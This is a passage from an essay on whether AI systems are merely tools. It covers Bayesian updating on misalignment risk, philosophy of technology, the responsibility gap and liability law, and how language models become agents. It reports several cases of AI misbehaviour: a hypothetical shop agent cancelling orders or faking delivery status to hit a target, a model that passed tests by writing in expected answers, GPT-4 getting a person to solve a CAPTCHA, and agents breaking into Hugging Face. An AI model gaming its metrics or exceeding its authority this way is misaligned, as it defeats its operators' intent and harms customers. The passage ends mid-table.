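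A person who rules out misalignment by definition gives it a probability of zero, and this affects how they can learn from events. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. Let R be the claim that the risk is real and E a new piece of evidence. The probability of R once the evidence is in is:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)]

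Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1% chance that AI agents will act against their users' intent in ways that matter. Then a test gives a worrying result that would occur 60% of the time if the risk were real and 3% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 20 to 1.

Among 10,000 hypothetical cases, the risk is real in 100, and the test result appears in 60 of those. The result also appears in 297 of the 9,900 cases where the risk is not real. So the result appears in 357 cases, and the risk is real in 60 of them, or about 17%. The person should still think the risk is probably not real, but should take it much more seriously than before.

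Someone who starts by giving the risk a probability of zero has no cases in which it is real, so the top of the fraction stays zero however many results come in. The table shows the effect of further evidence of the same strength, assuming the pieces are independent.

| Starting probability | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 44% |
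| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |

Three such results would bring a firm sceptic, who gave the risk one chance in 10,000, close to even odds. In practice the results would often come from the same few companies and similar kinds of test, so they would not be independent and the estimate should rise more slowly. Certainty at the opposite extreme is also a problem, because someone who is 100% certain that AI will escape human control cannot learn anything from years of well-behaved systems.

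Someone may define "tool" so strictly that a misaligned tool is impossible. The probability that a tool is misaligned is then correctly zero, but only because of the definition. Similarly, the probability that a purely accidental death was a murder is zero whatever the police statistics show, because murder requires intent, but that gives no information about how many people will die in accidents. Under the strict definition, the delivery agent was not a tool when it cancelled the orders, but the definition does not make the cancellations any less likely.

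### Calling it an accident

A defender of the tool view can accept the whole account of the delivery agent and still call the episode an accident. On this view, the owner worded the instruction badly, the company that sold the agent should have made it ask before cancelling anything, and both can do better next time. This is an honest reply, because the line between misalignment and accident is unclear, and an agent that cancels orders without asking is defective in much the same way as a kettle that does not switch itself off.

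People may take the risk of misalignment less seriously if it is called a product defect, because most people expect a defect to be obvious. When a kettle leaks or trips a fuse, someone sends it back. The delivery agent, however, appears to be succeeding. Its error log is empty and there are no more late deliveries, so an inspector who looks only for malfunctions will pass it. To find the defect, someone has to compare the outcome with what the owner wanted, which means asking the owner or the customers.

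People also expect accidents to become rarer as products improve. That was reasonable for the sepsis tool, because a better version would have missed fewer patients. A more capable delivery agent might understand the owner's wishes better and cause less trouble, but it might also find ways to reach zero late deliveries that a weaker agent would have missed, such as marking late parcels as delivered or quietly moving the promised dates. Either effect could be larger. Someone who sees the episode as an ordinary product defect will probably assume, without checking, that a more capable agent would cause less trouble.

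The precautions against accidents of this kind are fairly obvious: testing agents for unwanted ways of reaching a target, requiring a person's approval before they do anything hard to reverse, and keeping the means to undo what they have done. If the defender of the tool view supports these, the disagreement with people who say "misalignment" is largely about a word. Andreessen gives some sign of supporting such precautions in his interview with Stratechery, where he says that engineers test what they build, find out what the risks are and then work out how to contain them.

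The plan at the end of Andreessen's essay has AI companies building "as fast and aggressively as they can". It addresses the AI risks of misuse and Chinese dominance, but not accidents. If misalignment is a kind of accident, it changes from a risk that Andreessen rejects to one he does not mention.

### The record of past machines

Another defence rests on experience rather than definitions. People have built machines for thousands of years and learned to manage them, so they will probably learn to manage AI, which is also a machine. Andreessen made this case to Thompson, criticising the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a technology until they know it is safe. He thinks that if earlier generations had applied it to fire, the wheel and the microchip, people today would be much poorer and far more children would die. Thompson added the example of nuclear power,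 which he considers very safe compared with other power plants and their pollution, even counting the Soviet disasters.

This is a much better argument than the definitional one, because it is supported by evidence and could be weakened by it. The record justifies a low prior probability, but not zero. Someone who reasons this way could sensibly start at one in 10,000 and would then have to revise that estimate based on what agents do.

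How low a probability we should initially give misalignment depends on the historical record. Andreessen's examples mostly show that technology has been good for people on the whole. The record is more mixed on whether machines did what their users directed, since people learned to manage fire partly by watching cities burn. A fairer summary would be that machines have often got out of control and people have usually recovered. That supports hope about the eventual outcome, but it gives no reason to think a system can't act against its user's intent.

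Some critics object that "technology" is too broad a category to predict anything. They call the mistake a bucket error, which means treating several different things as one. The standard illustration is a child who cries after misspelling a word because she thinks that being a writer and spelling correctly are the same thing. "Technology" covers hair clips, ploughs, computer viruses and monitors that help people with diabetes stay alive. These have little in common that would help forecast how the next technology will turn out. Admirers of progress also tend to leave weapons out of the category, although nuclear and chemical weapons are technologies too, and governments restrict them with good reason.

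A defender can answer that a broad category is the best available when a technology is new, because a narrower one contains fewer cases, and a forecast from three cases is unreliable. It is also fair to treat "new technology usually turns out well" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override, much as people treat "lying is wrong". Critics who would rather classify AI as a "weapon" or an "alien mind" are not neutral either, because each label implies its own conclusion.

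Both sides have a point, and they could make progress by grouping machines by a relevant feature. The delivery agent caused trouble because it chose its own steps towards a target. Hammers and toasters never do that, so even a large number of them provides little evidence about machines that do. Trading programs, game-playing systems and the agents now in use do choose their own steps, and their record is short but growing.

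The argument from experience is also weak for the worst outcomes. Learning from mistakes works when people survive the mistake and can see what went wrong. Nobody could look back on an event that killed everyone, so the fact that no machine has ever destroyed civilisation is weaker evidence than it sounds. This objection does not apply to lesser harms, including almost everything a delivery agent could do, and for those Andreessen's method of fixing problems as they come up is often the right one.

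### Asking both sides for a test

Andreessen demands a testable hypothesis and also asks how anyone would know when the danger zone was near. The demand is reasonable, and it applies to both sides.

People who worry about misalignment can offer testable hypotheses about systems that exist. One hypothesis is that the delivery agent will cancel orders that the owner wants delivered in at least 1% of runs. A shop could test this by running the agent 1,000 times in a simulated order system and counting the runs in which it did so, and the experiment could easily refute the hypothesis. If the count was zero, the shop could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%, at least in conditions like those of the simulation. (The rule of three sets this limit at roughly three divided by the number of runs.) Repeating the experiment with each new version of the agent would also partly answer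 Andreessen's question about the danger zone, since a rising rate would be a warning.

They have more trouble with predictions about systems that nobody has built. No experiment today could refute the claim that a vastly more capable AI would escape human control in 2040. Tests of current agents provide some evidence about later ones, but we still need an argument that the pattern will continue. Andreessen's complaint is partly justified here. Some critics add that safety writers also build their conclusions into their definitions.

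Thompson turned the demand around and asked Andreessen what result would change his own view. Andreessen told Stratechery, "we have these systems today", and asked whether they were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. This is a test, but a very lenient one, because a system could act against its users every day for years without declaring itself emperor. Its result would also come too late for anyone to use.

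Thompson replied that he had had "quite the encounter" with Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in some early conversations. Andreessen laughed and described a favourite internet joke, in which a monster from outer space is baffled that a human is not afraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email. The joke fairly depicts AI as a tool in the role sense, but it leaves open whether the monster will write the email the human had in mind.

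A more useful test would target the premise that a tool does only what people direct. Defenders of the tool view predict that whenever AI does harm, investigators will find a person who wanted the harm or made a mistake. But "mistake" can be defined broadly enough to cover any case. Every earthquake death, for example, could be blamed on whoever chose to build a city there. If any failure to prevent a harm counts as a mistake, no event could contradict the prediction, and the tool view fails Andreessen's own standard of testability.

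The defender can avoid this by saying in advance what careful people would do, such as writing clear instructions, testing the agent first, limiting its access and watching what it does. Researchers could then study agents whose operators had taken all these precautions. If such agents never acted against their operators' intent, the premise would have survived a serious test. If some did, the defender could add another precaution to the list, but if this happened after every failure, the list would eventually just describe what had gone wrong.

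## Tracing every harm to a person: neutral tools, blame and liability

People looked for a person behind every harm long before AI existed. This habit fits the common-sense view that people have purposes and technology is the means of carrying them out. On this view, asking what a machine did is the same as asking what somebody did with it. Philosophers have debated the view for decades, and lawyers rely on something close to it when they decide who pays for damage.

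### Heidegger on technology as a means

The best-known description of this view comes from a critic, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, he wrote that anyone would describe technology as a means to an end and as a human activity. The two descriptions belong together because choosing ends and finding means to them are human activities. He called the pair the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology.

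Heidegger calls the definition "uncannily correct", since it fits a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine as well as a sawmill in the Black Forest. It also fits a language model. But he objects that a correct description can miss what matters most, much as a timber merchant can describe a wood accurately in cubic metres and leave out nearly everything else about it.

Heidegger thinks the definition misses how modern technology leads people to see everything they meet as "standing-reserve", meaning supplies kept ready for further use. An old wooden bridge across the Rhine left the river as it was, whereas the power plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. People risk being treated the same way, as the term "human resources" already suggests. Heidegger calls this way of seeing "Enframing" and considers it more dangerous than any lethal machine.

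Heidegger writes that people are most at technology's mercy when they regard it as neutral, so critics of the phrase "just a tool" may want to cite him. He doesn't support the idea that machines turn against their users, however, and says there is "no demonry of technology". Hegel defined the machine as an autonomous tool, and Heidegger replies that a modern machine is "completely unautonomous" because it has its place only within a larger system of supply. The danger he describes, that people come to treat everything as supplies, would remain if every machine obeyed perfectly. It might even grow, since obedient machines make it easier to treat things this way.

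### Pitt: no values in the gun

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view in a 2014 paper whose title begins with the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argues for the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts are neither good nor bad and that people can judge only their uses. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person, and according to the thesis neither use makes the knife good or bad.

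His most careful critic is Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, who reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot find values that way.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second step, Pitt imagines asking someone to point to the value in a blueprint of a road bridge. They can point to a number, but it only gives the bridge's height above the road. They can't find a value in the finished bridge either, because it consists of bricks and stone, and nobody can say what colour a value is or how much it weighs. Pitt adds that people disagree about what an object stands for. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to a player, so it is unclear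 whose values the stadium would contain.

The "trivial sense" in the third step covers the value judgements that engineers make. Someone who picks a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has weighed money against safety. But every human decision involves this kind of weighing, so Pitt thinks it shows nothing special about technology.

Pitt also worries that people will blame machines to escape blame themselves. "Machines don't make you do anything", he writes, and whoever uses a gun to commit an act has chosen to do so. This is close to the tool view's claim that every harm can be traced to a person.

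The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is persuasive about murder, because a murderer has made a choice. It works less well for a pistol that goes off when dropped, since nobody chose to shoot. The example doesn't refute the neutrality thesis, which is about whether objects contain values, not whether they do what their holders want.

### Winner and Miller: values built into things

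Pitt chose a bridge because the political theorist Langdon Winner had argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some artefacts contain values. Winner's famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. According to Winner, the city planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses so that Black people who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Miller accepts it for the sake of argument.

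Another of Winner's examples is a machine, developed by researchers at the University of California, that harvested tomatoes in a single pass. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner does not think anyone plotted this, but he thinks the machine favoured large growers at the expense of small growers and farm workers.

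Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises. Against the first, he argues that a value can be present without being easy to detect. Built-in values often work best when nobody notices them. City benches with bars between the seats keep homeless people from sleeping on them, and most people who sit there briefly never think about it. An openly stated ban on sleeping would attract more protest.

Against the second premise, he argues that investigators can find values in an object by asking what reasons could explain its features. By his test, an object embodies a value if some function serves that value, the object needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench pass this test unless something else explains them, for example if they turn out mainly to help elderly people stand up.

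He also thinks built-in values matter because objects outlast the people who made them. On Winner's account, the bridges kept buses off the parkways long after official segregation had ended and Moses had lost his power. Rebuilding a bridge is harder than repealing a discriminatory rule by a vote.

Pitt fears that people will blame machines, but Miller replies that the point "cuts both ways", since arms dealers avoid blame by saying that they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, likewise presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a technician with no concern for politics. If artefacts can embody values, their designers have more to answer for, so Miller's argument assigns more responsibility to people than Pitt's does.

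Winner and Miller may well be right about values, but their objections do not show that machines act against the people who make or use them. The low bridges, if Winner's story is true, did what Moses wanted for decades. The bars on the bench also do what their designers wanted. These objects frustrate bus passengers and rough sleepers, whose wishes the designers had set aside. Neither the bridge nor the bench is misaligned in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

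Value-neutrality does not guarantee that a machine will do what its owner wants, either. The delivery agent had no politics built into it, and it still defeated its owner's purpose. Whether technology is value-neutral therefore does not settle whether it can be misaligned. Miller offers examples of a third kind, in which a product embodies a judgement its makers may never have noticed. Early colour film reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly because its makers had calibrated it for white customers. This is closer to a machine that departs from what its makers would say they wanted, but chemists could have predicted everything the film did.

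### The responsibility gap, step by step

A more direct challenge to the tool view came from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts, be free to make a decision and have real alternatives to choose from.
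2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker sets out in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who knows what to expect takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility goes back to the maker.
3. A learning machine alters its own behaviour during use, in response to surroundings the maker never saw. No manual can say exactly what it will do.
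4. Operators often cannot make up for this by watching the machine. It may know something they do not, like a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a district without a pathologist. It may also be too fast for them, like the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, then, nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It must blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with these cases.

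A burning candle illustrates the second step. If it sets fire to the curtains, the householder is at fault, because everyone knows how candles behave. If it explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody could expect a candle to do that. Matthias thinks a machine that learns falls between the two cases.

In one of his cases, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog, imagined as an advanced version of Sony's toy AIBO, adjusts its way of walking to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, although nobody told it to gallop and nothing in it has broken. While galloping round the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him.

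Like the delivery agent, the robot dog found an efficient way to reach its target, with side effects that its owner would not have accepted. Matthias also explains that better engineering will not simply remove such episodes, because a designer who wants a system to learn by trial and error has to let it make errors. People usually assume that a machine's mistake is really its programmer's, but Matthias thinks that assumption fails here.

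The weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth, because someone who cannot predict a particular act may still be able to foresee acts of that kind. Sony could not know that the dog would gallop into the hallway on a given afternoon. But an engineer who lets a robot experiment with its gait in a home with children can foresee that it will sometimes run into one, and can limit its speed. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls that a different point, but a defender of the tool view would consider it the main one.

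He also dismisses statistical assurances. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best guarantees nothing about the lift someone is waiting for, he says, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. But people already take responsibility for risks they know only as rates. A drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction without knowing which one. It is still responsible for testing the drug, printing the warning and deciding whether the benefit is worth the risk.

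Some cases will remain in which the maker took every known precaution and the machine still did harm. Matthias compares them to an ordinary Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth. If it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. Harm without a culprit already happens, but if he is right, machines that people bought to do useful work would start causing it regularly.

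### Replies: a person is always answerable

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. She argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial" means people made the thing, so by default people are responsible for it. As with other products, she would hold the owner or operator responsible for what an AI system does, or the manufacturer if it malfunctions. Matthias describes the same rule in his second step, but he and Bryson disagree about whether to keep it once machines learn.

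Bryson has a good reason for keeping responsibility with people. She points out that humans, as far as anyone knows, are the only animals that can negotiate about it. Dogs can learn where not to relieve themselves, but they cannot discuss who should clean up. If responsibility is something people arrange among themselves, a gap in it exists only because people have left it there.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who helped found computer ethics, reached a similar view in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). She argued that whether anyone will be responsible for future machines depends on human choices, not on how complex the machines become. Engineers, companies and courts could insist that no system be used until a named person agrees to answer for it.

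These replies are convincing about who should answer for the harm, but they don't refute most of Matthias's description. He and his critics can agree that the maker of the robot dog did not know it would gallop, though the critics add that the maker should answer anyway. Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility", which covers several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the responsibility gap into four, which concern deserving blame, being able to explain one's conduct to the people affected, being accountable to the public, and recognising a duty to prevent harm. Compensation can close some of these gaps and leave others open. A company might pay a victim's family in full and still be unable to tell them why its system acted as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that explanations also get harder to give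 as systems become more complex.

### How the law assigns liability

Courts have had little trouble deciding who should pay in small cases. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to a chatbot on the airline's website, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The actual policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused the refund.

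Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

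The ruling is sensible. Rivers did not need to explain why the chatbot gave a false answer, or to find that anyone at Air Canada wanted it to, or that anyone could have predicted that particular answer. The case is a clear example of a system contradicting its operator's policy, and of the operator having to pay for what the system told a customer.

California's legislature wrote a similar principle into law with AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a company whose agent deletes a customer's records cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

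AB 316 stops a developer from arguing that the agent acted alone, but defendants can still bring evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A developer may argue, for example, that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act as it did. If a court accepts that, the victim may get nothing, which is a legal version of Matthias's gap. Strict liability would close the gap, because a defendant would pay even without having been careless.

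The legislators also did not deny that AI systems act autonomously. The statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and there would be little reason to forbid defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously if that argument were never plausible.

Harms that depend on a state of mind pose a further difficulty for the law. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and in the United States a politician who sues a newspaper for libel must show that it knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a program with no intentions writes the false story, it might seem that nobody has committed the wrong. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, or treat the program as if it had the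 intention that its behaviour would suggest in a person. Responsibility would then fall on the people and companies who design and use the program. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human employee with software.

Ayres and Balkin use "agent" partly in the lawyer's sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. They share Andreessen's premise that today's AI has no intentions, but they conclude that the law needs to adapt, because a program without intentions can still pose risks when it acts on someone's behalf.

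### Answering for a harm and being able to prevent it

After any harm, one can ask who is accountable for it, what caused it and who could have stopped it. For a stabbing, the answer to all three is the person with the knife, and the tool view gets much of its appeal from cases like that. In other cases the answers differ, and the law has long allowed for this.

Employers are the most familiar example. If a courier firm's driver crashes while texting, the firm will usually have to compensate the victim, even if it forbids texting and trains its drivers well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The rule is useful partly because drivers can disobey their employers, so the firm's liability doesn't imply that they can't.

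The keeper of a tiger is in a similar position. In many legal systems, the keeper must pay for the damage if the tiger escapes, however strong the fence was. Courts are stricter with people who keep tigers than with people who keep cows because tigers are harder to control safely.

| Case | Who answers | What caused the harm | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courier texts at the wheel and crashes | The firm, and the driver too | The driver's choice | The driver |
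| A tiger gets through a well-built fence | The keeper | The tiger | Perhaps nobody, once it was there |
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates the refund policy | The airline | The chatbot's false answer | The airline, by testing or removing it |
| An agent cancels a shop's late orders | The shop, to its customers | The agent's choice of method | The shop, by requiring approval |
| A future agent gets round every known safeguard | The developer, under strict liability | The agent's actions | Possibly nobody, after launch |

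The courier and the tiger show that a company can be fully liable for a system it could not control, so good liability rules are no evidence that AI systems stay under control. Suppose a court ordered OpenAI to pay for every hour that Hugging Face's engineers spent on the break-in. The order would settle who is liable, and people could rightly say that the company should have contained the agents better. But the agents would still have attacked a target that nobody had given them, and the order would not make the next group of agents any more likely to stay contained.

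Someone could always have prevented the harm by never building the system, and that is a fair reason to hold developers liable. A keeper whose tiger attacks someone could likewise have prevented the attack by not buying the tiger. But if people had control only over the decision to build, then the system was out of control afterwards, which is what people who worry about misalignment fear.

### What liability does for control, and its limit

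A better argument for the tool view is that liability gives companies a strong reason to control their systems, even if it doesn't prove that they do. Johnson made this case in the magazine Reason, under the headline "Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check". She argued that lawyers, insurers and the press make the creators of automated tools afraid of liability. On this view, Matthias is wrong to expect responsibility to disappear as control does, because companies that know they will be responsible will keep control of their systems or decline to sell those they cannot control.

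Suppose a company is about to release an agent that has a 1% chance of causing £500 million of damage, and a £2 million monitoring system would cut the chance to 0.2%. If the company must pay for all the damage, monitoring saves it an average of £4 million (0.8% of £500 million). It will therefore buy the system without a regulator telling it to, and it has an incentive to look for cheaper and better ones. The company probably also knows more about its agent than a regulator would, which is an advantage of this approach.

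Now suppose the company is worth only £100 million. That is the most it can pay before going bankrupt, so monitoring saves it only £0.8 million on average, and it will not spend £2 million to save that. With these figures, any company worth less than £250 million will skip the monitoring, although the danger to the public is the same. Economists call such companies judgment-proof. The effect gets stronger as the possible damage grows. No company could pay for the most extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic, and there might be no court left to make it pay.

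Compulsory insurance helps because an insurer with more money has its own reason to demand monitoring, but only up to the amount that insurers will cover. In the 1950s, American insurers would not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It required operators to carry private insurance, promised government money beyond that and capped the total. Operators remained liable up to the cap, and victims and the public would have borne any cost above it.

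Fear of liability also prevents harm only when people know how to avoid causing it. An airline can check its chatbot's answers against its refund policy. An AI developer can limit what its agents have access to and test them before release, but if nobody yet knows how to make a very capable agent reliably do what its developer meant, a larger fine will not change that. The only safe choice left would be not to release the agent, and a company that expects its rivals to release theirs may take the risk instead.

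## What separates a tool from an agent

A product that only gives people information is usually easier for a company to control than one that also acts for them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks some of the gloomiest writing about AI ignores this difference. His *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Reason, 2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

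Chilson objects to their definition of intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world" because he thinks understanding and acting are separate abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car. If intelligence includes steering, he argues in Reason, then any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. The alignment problem then becomes true by definition for all intelligent systems, when it should be a hypothesis about how some of them might behave.

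Andreessen said that software has no goals, which rules out misalignment by definition. Chilson accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building misalignment into their definitions.

### Prediction, steering and the charge of tautology

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does and compare it to an engine in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market does the work of prediction when it prices shares, and the chess program Stockfish does the work of steering when it forces checkmate whatever its opponent tries.

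They distinguish the two kinds of work because only prediction has a right answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest forecast scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but claiming to be 100% sure scores 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, she does best by being honest. The honest forecast then scores −0.50 on average, a claim of 99% scores −0.93, and a claim of 100% risks an infinite loss. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models, and any two systems that do well under it will make similar predictions, because they are predicting the same world.

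Skill at steering does not determine the destination. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war steer towards opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power will tend to correct an AI system's predictions, but will not correct the destination it steers towards.

Chilson is right that the book's definition of superintelligence already includes agency, which readers may not notice. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, the book defines superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every sort of steering and prediction. Anyone who agrees that superintelligence in this sense is coming has therefore agreed that a very capable agent is coming. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* makes a related objection to definitions that mix ability with the means to act, because people who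 lose their legs can achieve fewer of their goals, but it would be odd to call them less intelligent.

But misalignment does not follow from the definition. An AI that steered skillfully towards exactly what people wanted would also count as intelligent, and Stockfish is a small example. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a superintelligence is possible in principle but very hard to build, because no simple score measures whether a system is steering where people want it to. They could be wrong about that, so their central claim is a hypothesis rather than a tautology.

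Their best reply to people who dislike the definition is "Words are just words". Readers can replace "artificial intelligence" with "artificial prediction and steering" throughout the book without changing the argument. The claim is then about what will happen if companies build systems that predict and steer, as companies that sell AI agents are trying to do.

They also argue that a system can't predict very well without planning, because predicting the physical world requires designing and running experiments, and changing course if, say, the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. Chilson answers that this only shows that systems that can't act will be worse at some predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will beat one that can't, but it still won't control the weather.

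He is right that running an experiment is a long way from controlling the world, but a system can be misaligned with much less power than that. For example, a system that orders its own magnets can spend money its owner wanted to keep.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Chilson writes that steering needs "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals" as well as prediction. Actuators are the parts a machine uses to act, such as a robot's motors. He calls large language models "prediction without steering". Developers turn such a model into an agent in several stages, and the agent that cancelled an online shop's late orders shows what each stage adds.

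Developers begin by training a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Given the words "My parcel is late, so I", it continues as a person might, perhaps with a complaint or a joke. It has no tendency to get the parcel delivered, so Chilson's description fits it well.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model produces thousands of answers and gets a score for each, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* compares the scores to carrots and sticks. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist in the title, compares the process to growing a plant or an animal, because developers provide the conditions without fully controlling the result. After this stage, the model gives useful advice about late parcels.

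The next stage applies the same method to whole sequences of actions. Developers set problems with answers that a computer can check, such as programming tasks, and reward the model for the steps that led to a solution. This teaches the model to steer towards a result, since the training favours whatever steps reach it. TIME reports that the best score on one test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024.

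Training can also teach a model to steer toward an outcome nobody intended. Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent in a simulated order system, with a score that combines punctuality and cost. Moving late parcels to a faster courier scores 0.9, and cancelling them scores 1. At first the model chooses the courier nine times out of ten, since most people in its training text would do the same. If each round of training raises the odds of cancelling by 10%, the model is about equally likely to choose either after 23 rounds. After 46 rounds, it cancels about nine times out of ten. Real training is messier, but it also favours whatever scores best.

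Finally, a developer connects the model to a scaffold, which carries out its requests and returns the results. The shop's scaffold might include the owner's instructions, a list of the operations the order system allows, a file for the agent's notes, and a timer that starts the agent at six every morning. All of this can be fairly short, ordinary code that a programmer can read.

The difference between the model and the scaffold matters for one of Chilson's main arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems through training, so nobody can fully specify the systems' goals. Chilson replies that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and execute use traditional, interpretable techniques, and are therefore "crafted, not grown". That is true of the scaffold, but most of the planning happens in the model. The scaffold passes the list of late orders to the model, and the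 model's output names the next step. The plan to cancel 50 orders comes from the trained network, and reading the scaffold would show only that the agent could cancel them.

Chilson's point still has practical value, because the crafted part can limit what the agent is able to do. If the scaffold has no operation for cancelling orders, the agent can't cancel any through it. But developers have much less control over what the agent does within those limits. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can't make AIs into docile tools "just because they wish it so". They mention Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, although neither its users nor its developers wanted that.

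### The agents of 2026 against Chilson's list

Today's agents have feedback. If the order system rejects a change of courier because a postcode is missing, the scaffold passes the error message to the model, which can respond by requesting a postcode lookup. An agent that could not respond to errors would fail at most jobs longer than a few steps.

Agents have only partial memory. During a task, the scaffold keeps a record of what has happened and shows the model some or all of it at each step. Between tasks, an agent can reread notes it saved earlier. The model itself usually stays the same from one day to the next, so the agent resembles a person who remembers nothing from yesterday and relies on a diary. Good notes can still support a long project.

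Agents can act in many ways on computers but in few ways in the physical world. An agent with access to email and a payment account can order goods, hire people and delete files. It can also get around some of its physical limits by asking a person to help, as GPT-4 did in a test when it persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Robots that could replace the worker are much less common than software agents.

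Whether agents have persistent goals is the most disputed item. They can work towards one result for a long time. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But the goal usually comes from an instruction, and when the session ends, the agent stops pursuing it until someone or something starts the agent again. Chilson could reasonably say that the goal belongs to the shop owner and the agent only acts on it.

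This reply fails when an agent pursues something nobody wanted, as the shop's agent and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Those aims persisted long enough to cause harm, whether or not we call them goals.

By Chilson's own list, then, agents can steer for at least the length of a task, although language models on their own cannot. He can still say that this is far from steering a civilisation. He also argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would push back against a superintelligent AI, and that some complex systems are unpredictable even with enormous computing power. These are good reasons to doubt that any AI could control everything, but they are little help to a shop whose agent controls only the order book.

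### Accounts of agency by degree

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent, and several think agency comes in degrees. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions on which a system can score high or low. He discusses plain chatbots such as ChatGPT but wrote before today's agents existed, so the last column of the table applies his criteria to an agent like the shop's.

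| Dimension | What it requires | Plain chatbot | Agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
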